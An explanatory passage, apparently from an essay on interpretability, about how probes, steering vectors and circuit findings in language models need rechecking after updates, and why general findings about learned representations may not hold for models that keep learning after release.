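Any claim about a particular direction, feature or circuit in a model needs to be rechecked after updates. This takes little work for a probe. Tsatsos used only 450 labelled prompts, so a developer could run a similar set on every checkpoint, reset the cutoff and retrain the probe if its accuracy fell. For steering vectors, the developer needs to test how adding or removing them changes the model's behaviour, because the Llama results show that a direction can stay fairly similar while losing most of its effect. Circuits are harder to keep up to date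 because their connections change most and mapping them takes more work.

Findings about how training generally builds structure are more likely to hold after an update. Researchers have found, for example, that networks represent many concepts as directions, that small and large models learn similar representations, and that fine-tuning tends to reuse existing features. These findings come from comparing many networks with different weights, so they don't depend on one network staying the same.

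These findings may still depend on how the networks were trained, which was usually a long pretraining followed by a few short stages. Fine-tuning can reuse existing concepts because pretraining has already supplied most of what a chat model needs. A model that spent years learning about software, events and ideas that didn't exist when its pretraining ended might have to form many new concepts, and a dictionary made before release would have no entries for them.
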